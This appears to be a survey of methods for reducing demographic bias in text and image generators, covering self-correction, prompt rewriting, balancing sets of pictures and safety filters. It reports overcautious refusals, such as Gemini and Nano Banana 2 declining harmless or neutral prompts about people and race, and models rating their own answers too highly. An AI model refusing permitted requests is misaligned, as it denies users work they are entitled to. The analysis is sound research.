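| Unmodified | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Selection | 3.00 | 1.65 | 4.65 |
| Revision | 1.08 | 1.15 | 2.23 |
| Self-audit | 2.65 | 1.40 | 4.05 |
| Selection with gate | 2.39 | 0.19 | 2.58 |
| Revision with gate | 2.21 | 0.51 | 2.72 |
| Self-audit with gate | 2.72 | 0.32 | 3.04 |

Selection used three candidates per word here, each from a separate call. A system that reads the candidates from the model's list of probabilities would need only one generator pass. Revision takes little compute because most words pass the first check, and the model revised only about one in 12. However, it takes more compute than the table shows, because the measure counts each written criticism as one pass, although the judge has to generate it token by token.

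The gate exploits the fact that most words, such as "the" or "walked", carry no stereotype. Before starting a correction, the system asks the generator whether the proposed word could reinforce a stereotype in this context. If the answer is no, the word stays. With $\phi$ for the share of words that the gate flags and $d$ for the extra generator passes that a correction needs, the average number of generator passes per word is

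$$2 + \phi d$$

Suppose a correction needs three extra passes and the gate needs one. Without the gate, each word takes four passes. The gate flagged 13% of words for GPT-4o-mini, which would reduce the average to about 2.4 passes. For Gemma 3 it flagged 95.5%, which would raise the average to about 4.9, more than using no gate at all.

Llama flagged 19.5% of words and Qwen 6.5%. Raheem describes the gate as well calibrated for Qwen and GPT-4o-mini, but nobody labelled the words by hand, so Qwen's low rate could mean that it missed biased ones. With GPT-4o-mini, the gated methods scored between the full methods and the unmodified model on fairness, which suggests that the gate missed some biased words.

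Even for GPT-4o-mini, the gate increased the total for revision from 2.23 to 2.72 passes per word, because it saved 0.64 judge passes but added 1.13 generator passes. It saves compute only if a judge pass uses at least 1.8 times as much as a generator pass.

### When "him" scores 0.30 and "her" scores 1.00

One of Raheem's prompts is an unfinished sentence in which a new lead surgeon walks into the operating room and all the nurses look to someone. Unmodified GPT-4o-mini continued with "him", and the judge gave the text a fairness score of 0.30. Revision and self-audit changed "him" to "her", which scored 1.00, as did a version with "them".

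As with the pictures of chief executives, the bias lies in how often the model makes the surgeon a man, which the judge can't detect from one story. Suppose 80 of 100 drafts use "him" and 20 use "her". If the judge rejects all 80 and the model changes each to "her", every story passes, but all 100 surgeons are now women. The distributional bias has grown and reversed direction. To reach an even split, the system would have to revise 30 of the 80 at random and release the other 50 despite their low scores.

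The other results also depend heavily on this one judge. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the criticisms and gave the final scores, much as GPT-4 did in the BiasFilter tests, which may explain some of revision's lead over selection. GPT-4o-mini also graded its own writing, and Anantaprayoon and colleagues found that it scored its own answers too highly, at least within the same conversation. No people rated the texts for fairness, so a score of 0.92 shows only that GPT-4o-mini rated them highly.

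### Prompting compared with training

In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) compared four prompting methods with four training methods. The prompting methods were a one-line warning against bias, reprompting, having the model rewrite the user's request before answering it, and having it reason step by step about how to avoid bias. They tried these on seven models, including GPT-4o-mini.

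They applied the training methods to the six models with downloadable weights. One method fine-tunes the model on answers that contradict stereotypes. Another uses DPO on pairs of answers, one stereotyped and one that contradicts the stereotype. Safe RLHF trains the model with separate scores for helpfulness and harm. The task vector method trains a biased copy of the model and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights.

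Their measure, the Bias-Free Score, is the percentage of answers that don't follow the stereotype. With $n_s$ for stereotyped answers, $n_a$ for answers that go against the stereotype and $n_u$ for "unknown" and similar answers, it is

$$\text{Bias-Free Score} = 100 \times \frac{n_a+n_u}{n_s+n_a+n_u}$$

In the BBQ part, the model is told to choose between two people or groups in each of 15,678 unanswerable questions. In the FairMT dialogues, three automated judges vote on whether the last reply is biased. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The fourth column, calculated from the published figures, gives stereotyped choices as a percentage of the answers that named someone.

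| Method | BBQ score | "Unknown" answers | Stereotyped share of the rest | FairMT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 52.4 | 24.6% | 63% | 76.8 |
| Warning | 52.6 | 22.1% | 61% | 89.2 |
| Reprompting | 82.7 | 66.2% | 51% | 83.0 |
| Rewriting the request | 95.5 | 93.2% | 65% | 78.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 82.8 | 70.3% | 58% | 94.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 52.1 | 12.8% | 55% | 82.1 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 37.3% | 66% | 82.5 |
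| Safe RLHF | 46.1 | 16.3% | 64% | 88.7 |
| Task vector | 82.8 | 72.4% | 62% | 80.6 |

On average, prompting outscored training on both tests for all six models. Step-by-step reasoning gave the highest FairMT score for all seven models, between 94.4 and 98.6. The warning usually ranked second or third on FairMT and used the fewest tokens. For Llama's BBQ test, it used 1.2 million, compared with 1.6 million for reprompting, 2.2 million for step-by-step reasoning and 6.9 million for rewriting the request. Rewriting also worked poorly on long dialogues, where the new request sometimes meant something different from the original.

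Rewriting the request has the best BBQ score in the table, but mostly because the model then rarely named anyone. When it did, it picked the stereotyped option 65% of the time, about as often as before. Reprompting reduced that share to 51%.

A public reviewer of *BiasFreeBench* (2026) raised a related objection, that the score rewards evasion and that the questions demand a choice without offering "unknown". Xu and colleagues replied that the "unknown" category also includes thoughtful answers, such as saying there is not enough information. When they repeated the test with "unknown" as a listed option, the unmodified Llama's score rose from 52.4 to 71.0 and Qwen2.5 7B's from 44.3 to 94.9. The forced choice therefore accounted for most of Qwen2.5's apparent bias. None of the eight methods had raised its score above 87.2 in the original test.

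The comparison also somewhat understates what training can do. Fine-tuning and DPO used examples that contradict stereotypes, such as describing a physicist as a young woman with perfect vision, rather than examples of declining to guess. After fine-tuning, Llama answered "unknown" only half as often, which lowered its BBQ score. Different training data can produce much better results. Feng and colleagues' retrained Qwen3-8B scored 97% on BBQ, although its training had included BBQ questions.

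Task vectors, the strongest training method, also had the worst side effects. They lowered Llama's accuracy on a reading test by 22.6 percentage points, while the other three training methods changed it by less than two. Xu and colleagues didn't run the same check on the prompting methods.

### When a second attempt makes answers worse

Feng and colleagues tested how self-correction affects general ability by asking four models to correct their own answers. The models had 7 or 8 billion weights and had not been retrained for this task. The average score over six fairness tests and two reasoning tests fell by 6.5 to 13.5 points. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 81.8% to 67.2% on school mathematics problems, where there was no social bias to remove.

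One likely cause is that a request to correct an answer implies that the answer is wrong. Anantaprayoon and colleagues cite earlier work in which models told to find a mistake tended to assume there was one. This is a reason to request a revision only after a separate critic or detector has flagged the draft. Feng and colleagues trained a model to correct itself, and there a second attempt did help, but by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on average.

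The two studies found opposite effects from reprompting on BBQ itself. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 69.8% to 50.2% in the test by Feng and colleagues but improved by 30 points in *BiasFreeBench*. The Bias-Free Score's lenient treatment of counter-stereotyped answers doesn't explain this, because the share of "unknown" answers also rose. Differences in the instructions or the choice of questions are more likely explanations. If either is right, developers can't assume reprompting will help without testing the exact prompt.

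*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) describes self-correction as effective against bias and toxicity but superficial, citing evidence that it hardly changes the model's internal activations. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) likewise reports that models rely on shallow heuristics when they correct stereotypes. A correction that depends on surface cues can fail when the setting changes. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, for example, instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included details about a real company.

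## Filtering and balancing sets of images

An image filter can block a degrading picture, just as a text filter can block a stereotype. But if 95 of 100 pictures of "a CEO" show men, the filter would still pass them all, because no picture is degrading on its own. To balance the set, the system needs to keep track of what it has already shown.

A system could toss a coin before each picture to decide whether to request a woman or a man. Over thousands of pictures this comes close to an even split, but small sets vary widely. In ten pictures, a fair coin gives exactly five of each only 25% of the time, and eight or more of one gender 11% of the time. A system that keeps count and always requests the group with fewer pictures so far gives five of each, provided that the generator produces the group requested. *FairGen* (Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, 2025) argues for counting for this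 reason and adds that the results of random choices vary most when the generator often fails to produce the requested group.

### The cost of discarding surplus pictures

The simplest way to use a count is to generate pictures as usual and reject those from any group that already has enough. Suppose a generator shows women 5% of the time and the goal is 50 women and 50 men. After about 53 pictures, the system has its 50 men but only two or three women. It then discards every further picture of a man until the 50th woman appears. On average, this takes about 1,000 pictures in total, or ten for each one kept, but the total varies by chance and could easily be 800 or 1,200.

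With $p_i$ for the share of group $i$ in the generator's normal output and $t_i$ for its target share, the number of pictures generated for each one kept is roughly

$$\max_i \frac{t_i}{p_i}$$

The group furthest below its target therefore determines how many pictures must be generated for each one kept. For women in the example, that number is 0.5/0.05, or 10. For a group that appears 1% of the time and should make up half the set, it would be 50. Lowering the target for women to 31%, their share of US chief executives, would reduce the number from 10 to about six.

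Balancing several attributes at once requires generating many more pictures. Suppose the set should also contain seven racial groups in equal numbers, and the rarest appears in 2% of the generator's pictures. Balancing race alone would require generating about seven pictures for each one kept. If race and gender are independent in the generator's output, women of that group appear in only 0.1% of pictures but should make up one-fourteenth of the set. Balancing both then requires about 71 pictures for each one kept, the product of the ratios for race and gender alone. Adding three age bands in equal numbers, the rarest appearing in 10% of pictures, raises this to about 238. A set with two pictures of each of the 42 combinations would take about 20,000 attempts. These figures also assume that the attribute classifier makes no mistakes.

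Discarding doesn't work for a user who asks for one picture, because there are no extra pictures to choose from. A service could keep a count across users and discard pictures of men whenever women were underrepresented, but each request made at those times would require generating 20 pictures on average, and about one in 20 of those requests would require at least 59. Discarding is more practical for anyone who prepares a large set in advance, such as a stock-photo library.

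### DebiasPI: count, then change the prompt

Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *DebiasPI*, built a loop that prompts the model for the missing group instead of waiting for it to appear. They designed it for a newsroom editor who can use a commercial image model only through its text interface. They used OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which newer models have since replaced, to illustrate 200 headlines about career success, such as "From School Janitor to Esteemed School Superintendent". They had instructed ChatGPT to write the headlines without mentioning names, gender or race.

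The user starts by setting the number of pictures wanted for each group, for example 25 women and 25 men. The loop then works as follows:

1. The system sends the model a headline and the list of groups with their target numbers. The model chooses a group and generates a picture of a person from it.
2. The system labels the picture, either by asking the model which group it has shown or by running an external classifier.
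3. The system subtracts one from the number still needed for that group.
4. When a group's number reaches zero, the system changes the prompt to tell the model to stop showing that group. The loop ends when every number is zero.

The model can generate any group that hasn't reached its limit, so its bias shapes the early pictures and most of the correction comes late. In a run of 50 pictures with nine racial groups, the model reached its limit of six pictures of Black people by the 35th picture and generated none after that. An editor who stopped halfway could have a skewed set. Bonna and colleagues suggest splitting a long run into smaller batches with the same target, so that the limits take effect sooner.

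They also tested what prompts achieve without any counting. The table shows the gender split.

| Prompt | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Headline only | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| List of two genders | 71% | 29% |
| List of two genders, with a request for equal shares | 56% | 44% |
| List of nine racial groups | 54% | 46% |
| List of nine racial groups, with a request for equal shares | 52% | 48% |

With 200 pictures, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the last three rows don't differ clearly from an even split or from one another. Changing the prompt can reduce the number of pictures that need to be generated before filtering. At the first row's rate of 1.5% women, getting 50 pictures of women by discarding those of men would require about 3,300 pictures, though that estimate rests on only three pictures of women.

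With counting, the run of 50 pictures had five or six people from each racial group. Without it, the numbers ranged from one Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander to ten Black people. When the target was 90% women, the run produced 45 women and five men, which an external classifier confirmed. When the target was 90% White people, only 40 of the 50 people (80%) were White, although Bonna and colleagues say the target was met exactly.

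The even racial split is weaker evidence than it looks. Bonna and colleagues name automatic tools for labelling gender, age and skin tone but none for race, so the racial count probably relied on DALL-E 3's own labels. If so, an image counted towards the target for a racial group whenever it had that group's label, even if the label didn't match the picture.

Counting the groups in a set of pictures can also miss bias within a single picture. In an earlier test, 93 of 200 pictures had two panels, one showing a person before success and the other after it. In 14 of them the person's skin tone changed, always from darker to lighter. Four human annotators labelled these pictures using written instructions and examples. A system that counts groups therefore needs to check individual pictures too.

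### One count or many

DebiasPI keeps one count for the whole run, so a balanced total can hide imbalances between subjects. If the headlines about business come first, most of their images may show men, leaving mostly women for the other subjects. Similarly, an online service with a single count could offset images of male chief executives with images of female nurses.

FairGen keeps a separate count for each kind of prompt. It converts a new prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares the list with stored clusters of earlier prompts. If a cluster is close enough, FairGen steers the new picture towards the group that is under-represented in that cluster. Otherwise it starts a new cluster. When its memory is full, it regroups the clusters and keeps the most informative ones.

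Kang and colleagues report that FairGen cut the gender bias score of Stable Diffusion 2 by 68.5%, from 0.734 to 0.231, on prompts with detailed scenes. Adding a randomly chosen gender to the prompt cut it by 31%. The score is defined as the absolute difference between the actual and target gender shares. With a target of one half, this difference can't exceed 0.5, so the published values must use some other scale, and the relative reductions are easier to interpret.

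Counting can explain only part of FairGen's advantage, because FairGen also steers images differently. But the test used ten pictures per prompt, and with so few, choosing each picture's group at random would miss an even split by 12 percentage points on average, even if the generator always produced the chosen group.

The memory creates a privacy risk because it stores a representation of users' prompts. It also has no relevant entries when the first prompt of a new kind arrives. Kang and colleagues suggest letting the user choose the group in that case, or tossing a coin. The system would therefore do little better than chance on unusual requests that few people repeat.

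A developer can avoid storing users' prompts by measuring the bias in advance. In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, He, Xue and colleagues (2024) generated 100 pictures of people with Stable Diffusion, and 74% showed men. They used the excess over an equal share, 0.24, to set how strongly to steer the model away from men. In the next 100 pictures, 48% showed men. After one more adjustment the share was 49%, a change far too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

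The same procedure reduced the share of the palest of six skin types from 38.4% to 17.2% in one round. Once the settings are right, the generator can serve single requests without a running count, but small sets will still vary by chance. The settings also need checking for each kind of prompt. Pictures of cashiers, for instance, started out 67% female, so a correction for too many men would have increased the imbalance.

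### Side effects on other attributes

Balancing a set of images by gender also changes how common other traits are, if those traits differ between the pictures of women and men. Suppose a set of 100 pictures of chief executives shows 95 men, 19 of them young, and five women, four of them young. Young people make up 23% of the set. Balancing it by gender raises their share to 50% if the age mix within each gender stays the same. The rarer a group is in the original set, the more balancing shifts the set toward that group's typical age, clothing or setting.

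The effect can be helpful. In Bonna and colleagues' tests, prompts that listed only racial groups produced nearly equal numbers of women and men. The list may not be the only cause, because these prompts also asked for a single person facing forward, while the headline-only prompt did not.

Skin tone became less varied, however. When the researchers balanced 50 pictures across nine racial groups, the faces were all medium brown on the ten-shade Monk scale. Even with a target heavily skewed towards light skin, DALL-E 3 never produced the four palest shades. The sample was small, and the software averaged the colour of the face's pixels, so lighting could explain some of the result. Still, a system that counted only race would have classed the set as balanced. Asking for balance in both gender and race, without counting, also gave a less even racial mix than asking for racial balance alone.

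Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *BiasConnect*, measured such effects in five image models, using 26 occupations and eight attributes, including gender, age, ethnicity, body type and clothing. To predict what balancing gender would do to pictures of musicians, they generated 48 pictures each for "musician", "male musician" and "female musician". A model that answers questions about images then labelled the people's ages. Combining the male and female pictures simulated a gender-balanced set. With $d$ for the distance between the age mix and an even one, the effect of balancing gender on age is

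$$S = d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{after}}$$

A negative value means the age mix got worse. To exclude chance differences, Shukla and colleagues kept only pairs of attributes with a statistically significant link ($p < 0.0001$).

For athletes, balancing ethnicity made the gender mix less even because most of the South Asian athletes were men. The score was −0.198, which for an attribute with two values means nearly 20 percentage points further from an even split. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025), a later version of the study, rescales the measure and reports the same effect as −0.40. The opposite happened with Stable Diffusion 3.5's librarians, who looked happy in informal clothes and serious in formal ones, so varying their clothes also varied their expressions.

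The researchers also applied an existing correction method, ITI-GEN, to Stable Diffusion 1.4, one attribute at a time. It usually reduced the bias it targeted, but it made bias in other attributes worse in 29.4% of cases. Some of these attributes, such as the setting, matter less for fairness than gender or race. The predictions from simulated sets correlated with ITI-GEN's actual effects at 0.70 on average, ranging from 0.40 for pharmacists to nearly 1 for nurses. The predictions are also sensitive to labelling, since changing 5% of the labels at random shifted the scores by 10%.

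Shukla and colleagues then used the predictions to decide which attribute to correct first. Their method, InterMit, lets the user weight the attributes, picks the one whose correction should help most overall, changes the prompts and measures the bias again. It stops when the weighted bias falls below 0.35. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, InterMit corrected an average of 2.38 attributes and left an average bias of 0.33, compared with 3.15 attributes and a bias of 0.52 for ITI-GEN. In one case, correcting ethnicity also reduced age bias enough that age needed no separate correction.

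Balancing can also reduce kinds of variety that no list of attributes captures. *Debias Anything* (2026) describes how steering towards a fairer mix empties rare regions of the space of possible images, and adds a second adjustment that pushes images back towards those regions.

### Unequal removal by safety filters

Many services run finished pictures through a safety filter, which can unbalance a set that the generator had balanced. These filters mainly look for nudity and sexual content, so they detect degrading stereotypes poorly. In the tests for *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), Stable Diffusion's safety checker let through 99.2% of pictures made from prompts describing culture-specific harms, and most of those it caught were sexual. Some of the pictures may not have shown what the prompt described, because the generator was an early version.

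The best evidence on unequal removal comes from real photographs. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three filters for "not safe for work" (NSFW) content on more than 22,000 harmless photographs of people from two collections, Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) and MSCOCO. The table shows how often each filter wrongly flagged a photograph.

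| Filter | GCC: women | GCC: men | MSCOCO: women | MSCOCO: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance (Stable Diffusion's checker) | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Many of the flagged women were eating, playing sport or posing for the camera. Leu and colleagues mapped which parts of the photographs most influenced CLIP-classifier and found that it responded most to faces, especially women's. In one photograph, it responded to a woman's face rather than to the much more exposed man beside her.

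How much filtering lowers the share of women depends on the filter. If 50 images of women and 50 of men went through CLIP-classifier with the GCC error rates, about 41 of the women and 50 of the men would remain, and the women's share would fall to 45%. With Stable Diffusion's own checker, their share would still be almost 50%.

All three filters flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people, but the darker-skinned sample was only about an eighth as large. They also flagged people aged 15 to 29 more often than those aged 30 to 64. The audit measured only false flags, so it can't show whether a filter with few false flags also misses more sexual images.

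Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) found smaller gaps in art. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, they ran three filters on 3,173 artistic nudes and counted every flag as a mistake. Two filters flagged female nudes more often than male ones (8.3% vs. 5.5% and 7.7% vs. 4.5%). The third flagged about 35% of both.

Generated pictures are harder to judge because a generator may itself sexualise women more than men. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) compares NSFW detections in generated pictures by gender and race, but warns that such detectors tend to flag women more often. A gap in those results could therefore come from the generator, the detector or both.

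A system that keeps count can compensate for the filter by counting only the pictures that pass it. If the filter blocks a picture of a woman, the system tries again to produce one. This doesn't help when the service refuses the prompt. In the tests for *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 44.0% of prompts about race and 19.0% of those about professions. One of the refused prompts was a neutral one about Brahmins "in a general social perception". OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for only 0.3% of all prompts.

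Refusals can also depend on the country. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that DALL-E 3 refused 72% of political prompts in Chinese about China and 50% of those in Russian about Russia, but fewer than 17% for English-speaking countries. OpenAI's newer GPT-Image showed no major skew.

Dialect affects the filters that read prompts. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) compared 23,080 pairs of prompts across five English dialects and found gaps of up to 28 percentage points. One filter flagged too many harmless dialect prompts, while OpenAI's moderation service missed more of the toxic ones. The image generator treated the dialects much the same. Retraining a filter on balanced amounts of each dialect reduced the gap.

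## Rewriting image prompts and choosing the target

A service can avoid most of the waste of discarding surplus pictures by rewriting the prompt. DebiasPI does this in a loop for one editor's set of pictures, but a public service usually has to decide about each request separately, before generating anything.

Suppose a user types "a portrait of a veterinarian". The service then works in four steps:

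1. A language model or a simpler program checks whether the prompt describes a person and whether it gives that person's gender and race.
2. If either is missing, the service draws one at random, with probabilities that match its target distribution.
3. It adds the result to the prompt, which might become "a portrait of a South Asian woman who works as a veterinarian".
4. The image model generates a picture from the new prompt. The user may see only the picture.

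None of this requires access to the image model, though developers who have access can edit the text embedding instead of the words.

A service could also add "woman" to some prompts and leave the rest alone. With $p$ for the share of women in the model's normal output, $c$ for their share when the prompt asks for a woman, and $t$ for the target, the share of prompts to change is

$$f = \frac{t-p}{c-p}$$

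Suppose a model shows women in 5% of its pictures of chief executives. If it always follows a word added to the prompt to specify a woman, an even split requires changing 47% of prompts. If it follows the word only 90% of the time, an even split requires changing 53%. The right share of prompts to change differs between occupations. For the cashiers in He and colleagues' study, changing 47% of prompts would raise the share of women from 67% to about 83%. Stating a gender in every prompt avoids the need to know $p$, the share of women the model shows when prompts are unchanged, but the side effects of the added words can then affect every picture.

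### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI announced a correction of this general kind in July 2022, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. The correction was applied "at the system level" when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender. The target was the diversity of the world's population. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the correction. This ratio could mean a rise from 5% to 60% or from 1% to 12%, and it doesn't show how close the pictures came to the target.

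OpenAI didn't explain how the technique worked. According to NBC News's *No quick fix*, users suspected that it appended words to their prompts. One person described a rumour that the system added "male" or "female", or "Black", "Asian" or "Caucasian", at random. OpenAI mentioned "a range of approaches" in its reply to NBC but didn't confirm this one.

OpenAI was much more open about rewriting prompts for its next model, and the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes it as an official part of the product. ChatGPT turns a vague request into a detailed prompt and sends that to the image model. The people in images from an early trial tended to be white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to produce more varied descriptions. Who appears by default depends heavily on the subject, since Bonna and colleagues' headlines about career success produced almost only men.

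OpenAI also tested a second language model that rewrote the prompt again. On its internal score for following the rewriting guidelines, the original instructions got 60.8, the tuned instructions 64.0, and the tuned instructions with a second model up to 77.1. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. The tuned instructions alone achieved about a fifth of the largest measured improvement, but OpenAI launched that version, partly because a second rewrite would have added delay.

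The card includes several examples of over-correction. In one, a scene of "tiny potato kings" ended up with a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. In another, adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park changed the park as well as the man. A word describing one person can also change how another looks. When a prompt placed a female violinist beside an Asian guitarist, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but the word "African" didn't have this effect.

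*ChatGPT image bias*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), relays an account by Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben of instructions that Leben extracted from GPT-4 in December 2023. These required the model to specify gender and ancestry and to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". That rule had disappeared by the following month. Extracted text is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own documentation, because a chatbot can output instructions it was never given. If the text was genuine, the target had changed since 2022, because equal probabilities for each ancestry don't reproduce the world's population.

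The newsletter also describes a developer's complaint from January 2024 that a request for a child named Kate making pizza with friends had come back with Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern children. Rewriting can also cause problems unrelated to demographics. Popular AI cites a study in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce a given picture, and automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2.

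OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) introduced an image generator built into the language model itself. Such a model could in principle choose a person's appearance without writing the choice down, leaving users nothing to inspect. According to the newsletter Popular AI's summary of the card, OpenAI acknowledged that its demographic choices might not match particular cultures or regions and wanted the model to follow explicit preferences. The newsletter also reports that OpenAI's developer interface still rewrites image prompts and returns the new text in a field named "revised_prompt". Developers can therefore check whether a person's appearance came from the rewritten prompt or from the image model.

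More recent documentation gives less detail. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and turn "a basic prompt" into a researched picture. The card for the next version, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), covers sexual content, hate, violence and other prohibited material, but doesn't mention demographic balance or rewriting prompts to achieve it. Version 2.6 has since followed, according to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

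Despite this silence, OpenAI may still be balancing the people in its pictures. But *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* found a strong gender default in GPT Image 1.5, so any such correction in that model was not producing an even gender split.

### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known over-correction came from Google's Gemini app. About three weeks after it began offering pictures of people, users started sharing historically inaccurate images. Michigan Public reports in *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* that these included Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. The app also often blocked requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped the app from generating people, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable".

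In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had wanted a request for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a range of people, because its users live all over the world. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and over time the model became far more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless prompts as sensitive. Raghavan accepted that a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce what the user asked for.

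Some observers inferred that Gemini was secretly adding words to prompts. In Google's account, Raghavan mentions only "tuning". That term often means further training, but OpenAI also uses it for edits to DALL-E 3's written instructions, so we can't tell from Google's account whether the fault lay in the weights, in hidden instructions or in both.

A system that rewrites prompts can easily make the same historical mistake. "A German soldier in 1943" contains no word for race, so a program that looks only for explicit descriptions would treat race as unspecified and pick one at random. The program has to determine whether the context already implies a race, which requires some knowledge of history.

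### Testing diversity prompts on historical events

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how often diversity prompts cause such errors. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, has 600 entries about race and 156 about gender. Each entry pairs a real event with a group of participants, and lists which races or genders took part and which was most common.

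The researchers had GPT-4o suggest events from different periods and cultures. They then retrieved Wikipedia passages about the participants, and GPT-4o used these to label the groups. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

For each entry, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 had to show the faces of representative participants. The researchers tried the plain prompt and two additions, one asking for people from diverse groups and the other suggesting that anyone could have the role, whatever their gender or skin colour. FairFace then labelled every face. Two of the measures are

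$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{groups correctly shown} + \text{groups correctly absent}}{\text{possible groups}}$$

$$\text{divergence} = \frac{\text{groups shown} - \text{groups really involved}}{\text{possible groups}}$$

with both averaged over the pictures. Suppose only white people took part in an event, and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. Of FairFace's seven racial groups, the picture gets five right, for an accuracy of 71%. It also shows two groups too many, for a divergence of 29%.

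The table gives DALL-E 3's results with the second addition, along with three attempts to repair the damage.

| Prompt | Race: accuracy | Race: divergence | Gender: accuracy | Gender: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 19.0% | 78.4% | 5.2% |
| With diversity addition | 56.4% | 31.0% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Addition and step-by-step reasoning | 62.9% | 23.5% | 71.8% | 22.6% |
| Addition and facts recalled by a language model | 60.9% | 26.3% | 78.1% | 10.4% |
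| Addition and facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 14.4% | 79.3% | 0.9% |

Wan and colleagues report that diversity prompts increased divergence by 181.66% and reduced factual accuracy by 11.03%. Both figures are relative changes for DALL-E 3 alone. The first averages four increases, about 50% and 63% for race and just over 300% for each gender prompt. The gender increases are large mainly because divergence started at only 5.2%. The second matches a single comparison, the fall in gender accuracy from 78.4% to 69.7%. Across the four comparisons, DALL-E 3's accuracy fell by 6.7 to 8.6 percentage points. Stable Diffusion's fell by at most about one point for gender and five for race.

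The two image models have identical gender results in one row, to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The conclusion doesn't depend on that row, because the other gender prompt raised DALL-E 3's divergence by nearly the same amount.

The labelling probably inflates divergence, since a single mislabelled face adds a group to a picture. If a picture shows 20 white people and FairFace gets the race of each face wrong 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false group is 64%. This may be one reason DALL-E 3 appeared to show too many racial groups even with the plain prompt. OpenAI's own rewriting may be another, if it was active during the test.

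To reduce the errors, the researchers put a fact-finding step before the image model. In the more successful version, the system searches Wikipedia for the people involved in the event. A language model reads the passages, works out which groups took part and adds this to the image prompt. Accuracy was then higher than with the plain prompt for both race and gender (see table). With the other diversity addition, gender accuracy was 77.5%, just below the plain prompt's 78.4%.

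Asking the language model to think step by step was less reliable. Even when it had inferred that only men took part in an event, the request for diversity could lead it to plan a picture that included women. Facts recalled from the model's memory helped much more with gender than with race.

The retrieval result somewhat overstates how well the system works, because the system found its facts through the same kind of Wikipedia search that the researchers used to create the answer key. If Wikipedia omits a group from an event, the picture and the key will probably contain the same mistake. DoFaiR also contains only historical prompts, so it doesn't test whether the extra step would preserve variety in pictures of present-day veterinarians or chief executives. A search would find that most chief executives are men, and the provider would still have to decide whether its pictures should match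 that proportion.

### Which mix to aim for

The table applies four possible targets to 100 pictures of a chief executive. The workforce figure is the US share that Gupta and Brown use.

| Target | Women in 100 pictures | Ethnic mix |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | The same share for every group on a list |
| US workforce | 31 | That of US chief executives |
| User's local population | About 50 | That of the user's region |
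| Historical record, large US company in 1950 | Close to 0 | Almost entirely white |

Equal shares are the natural choice if one thinks that "a chief executive" leaves gender open and that a service should not fill the gap with a stereotype. The service then treats no group as the norm and others as exceptions, and it needs no statistics. But someone who learned about business from these pictures would conclude that women already run half of all companies, and pictures used to illustrate an article about inequality in management would hide that inequality.

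For ethnicity, equal shares also depend on how the service divides people into groups. With FairFace's seven categories, East Asian and Southeast Asian people together would make up two-sevenths of the pictures (29%). If the service combined them into one category, their share would fall to one-sixth (17%).

Matching workforce shares makes pictures more accurate. User studies cited by Smith and colleagues suggest that pictures shape beliefs about who does a job. If so, pictures that match the workforce should mislead people least. The objection is that the workforce partly reflects past exclusion. If seeing few women in a job discourages girls from considering it, accurate pictures could help preserve the imbalance.

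The accurate figure is also hard to find. The 31% applies to chief executives in general in the United States, and the share is lower at the largest companies. A global service would need figures for thousands of occupations in every country. Small groups would still rarely appear, since a group with 2% of the jobs would be missing from 92% of sets of four pictures.

The best case for matching images to the local population is a request like that of a Nairobi clinic that needs a picture of a doctor for a leaflet and probably wants someone who could work there. OpenAI concedes that DALL-E 3's default may not match the population of any particular culture or region. But a local target would require the service to know where the user is, and the user may not be where the image will be used. A designer in Oslo could be making the Nairobi leaflet, for example. A local target could also make a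 small minority almost invisible in pictures generated for its own members. For gender, a local target hardly differs from equal shares, because about half of most populations are women.

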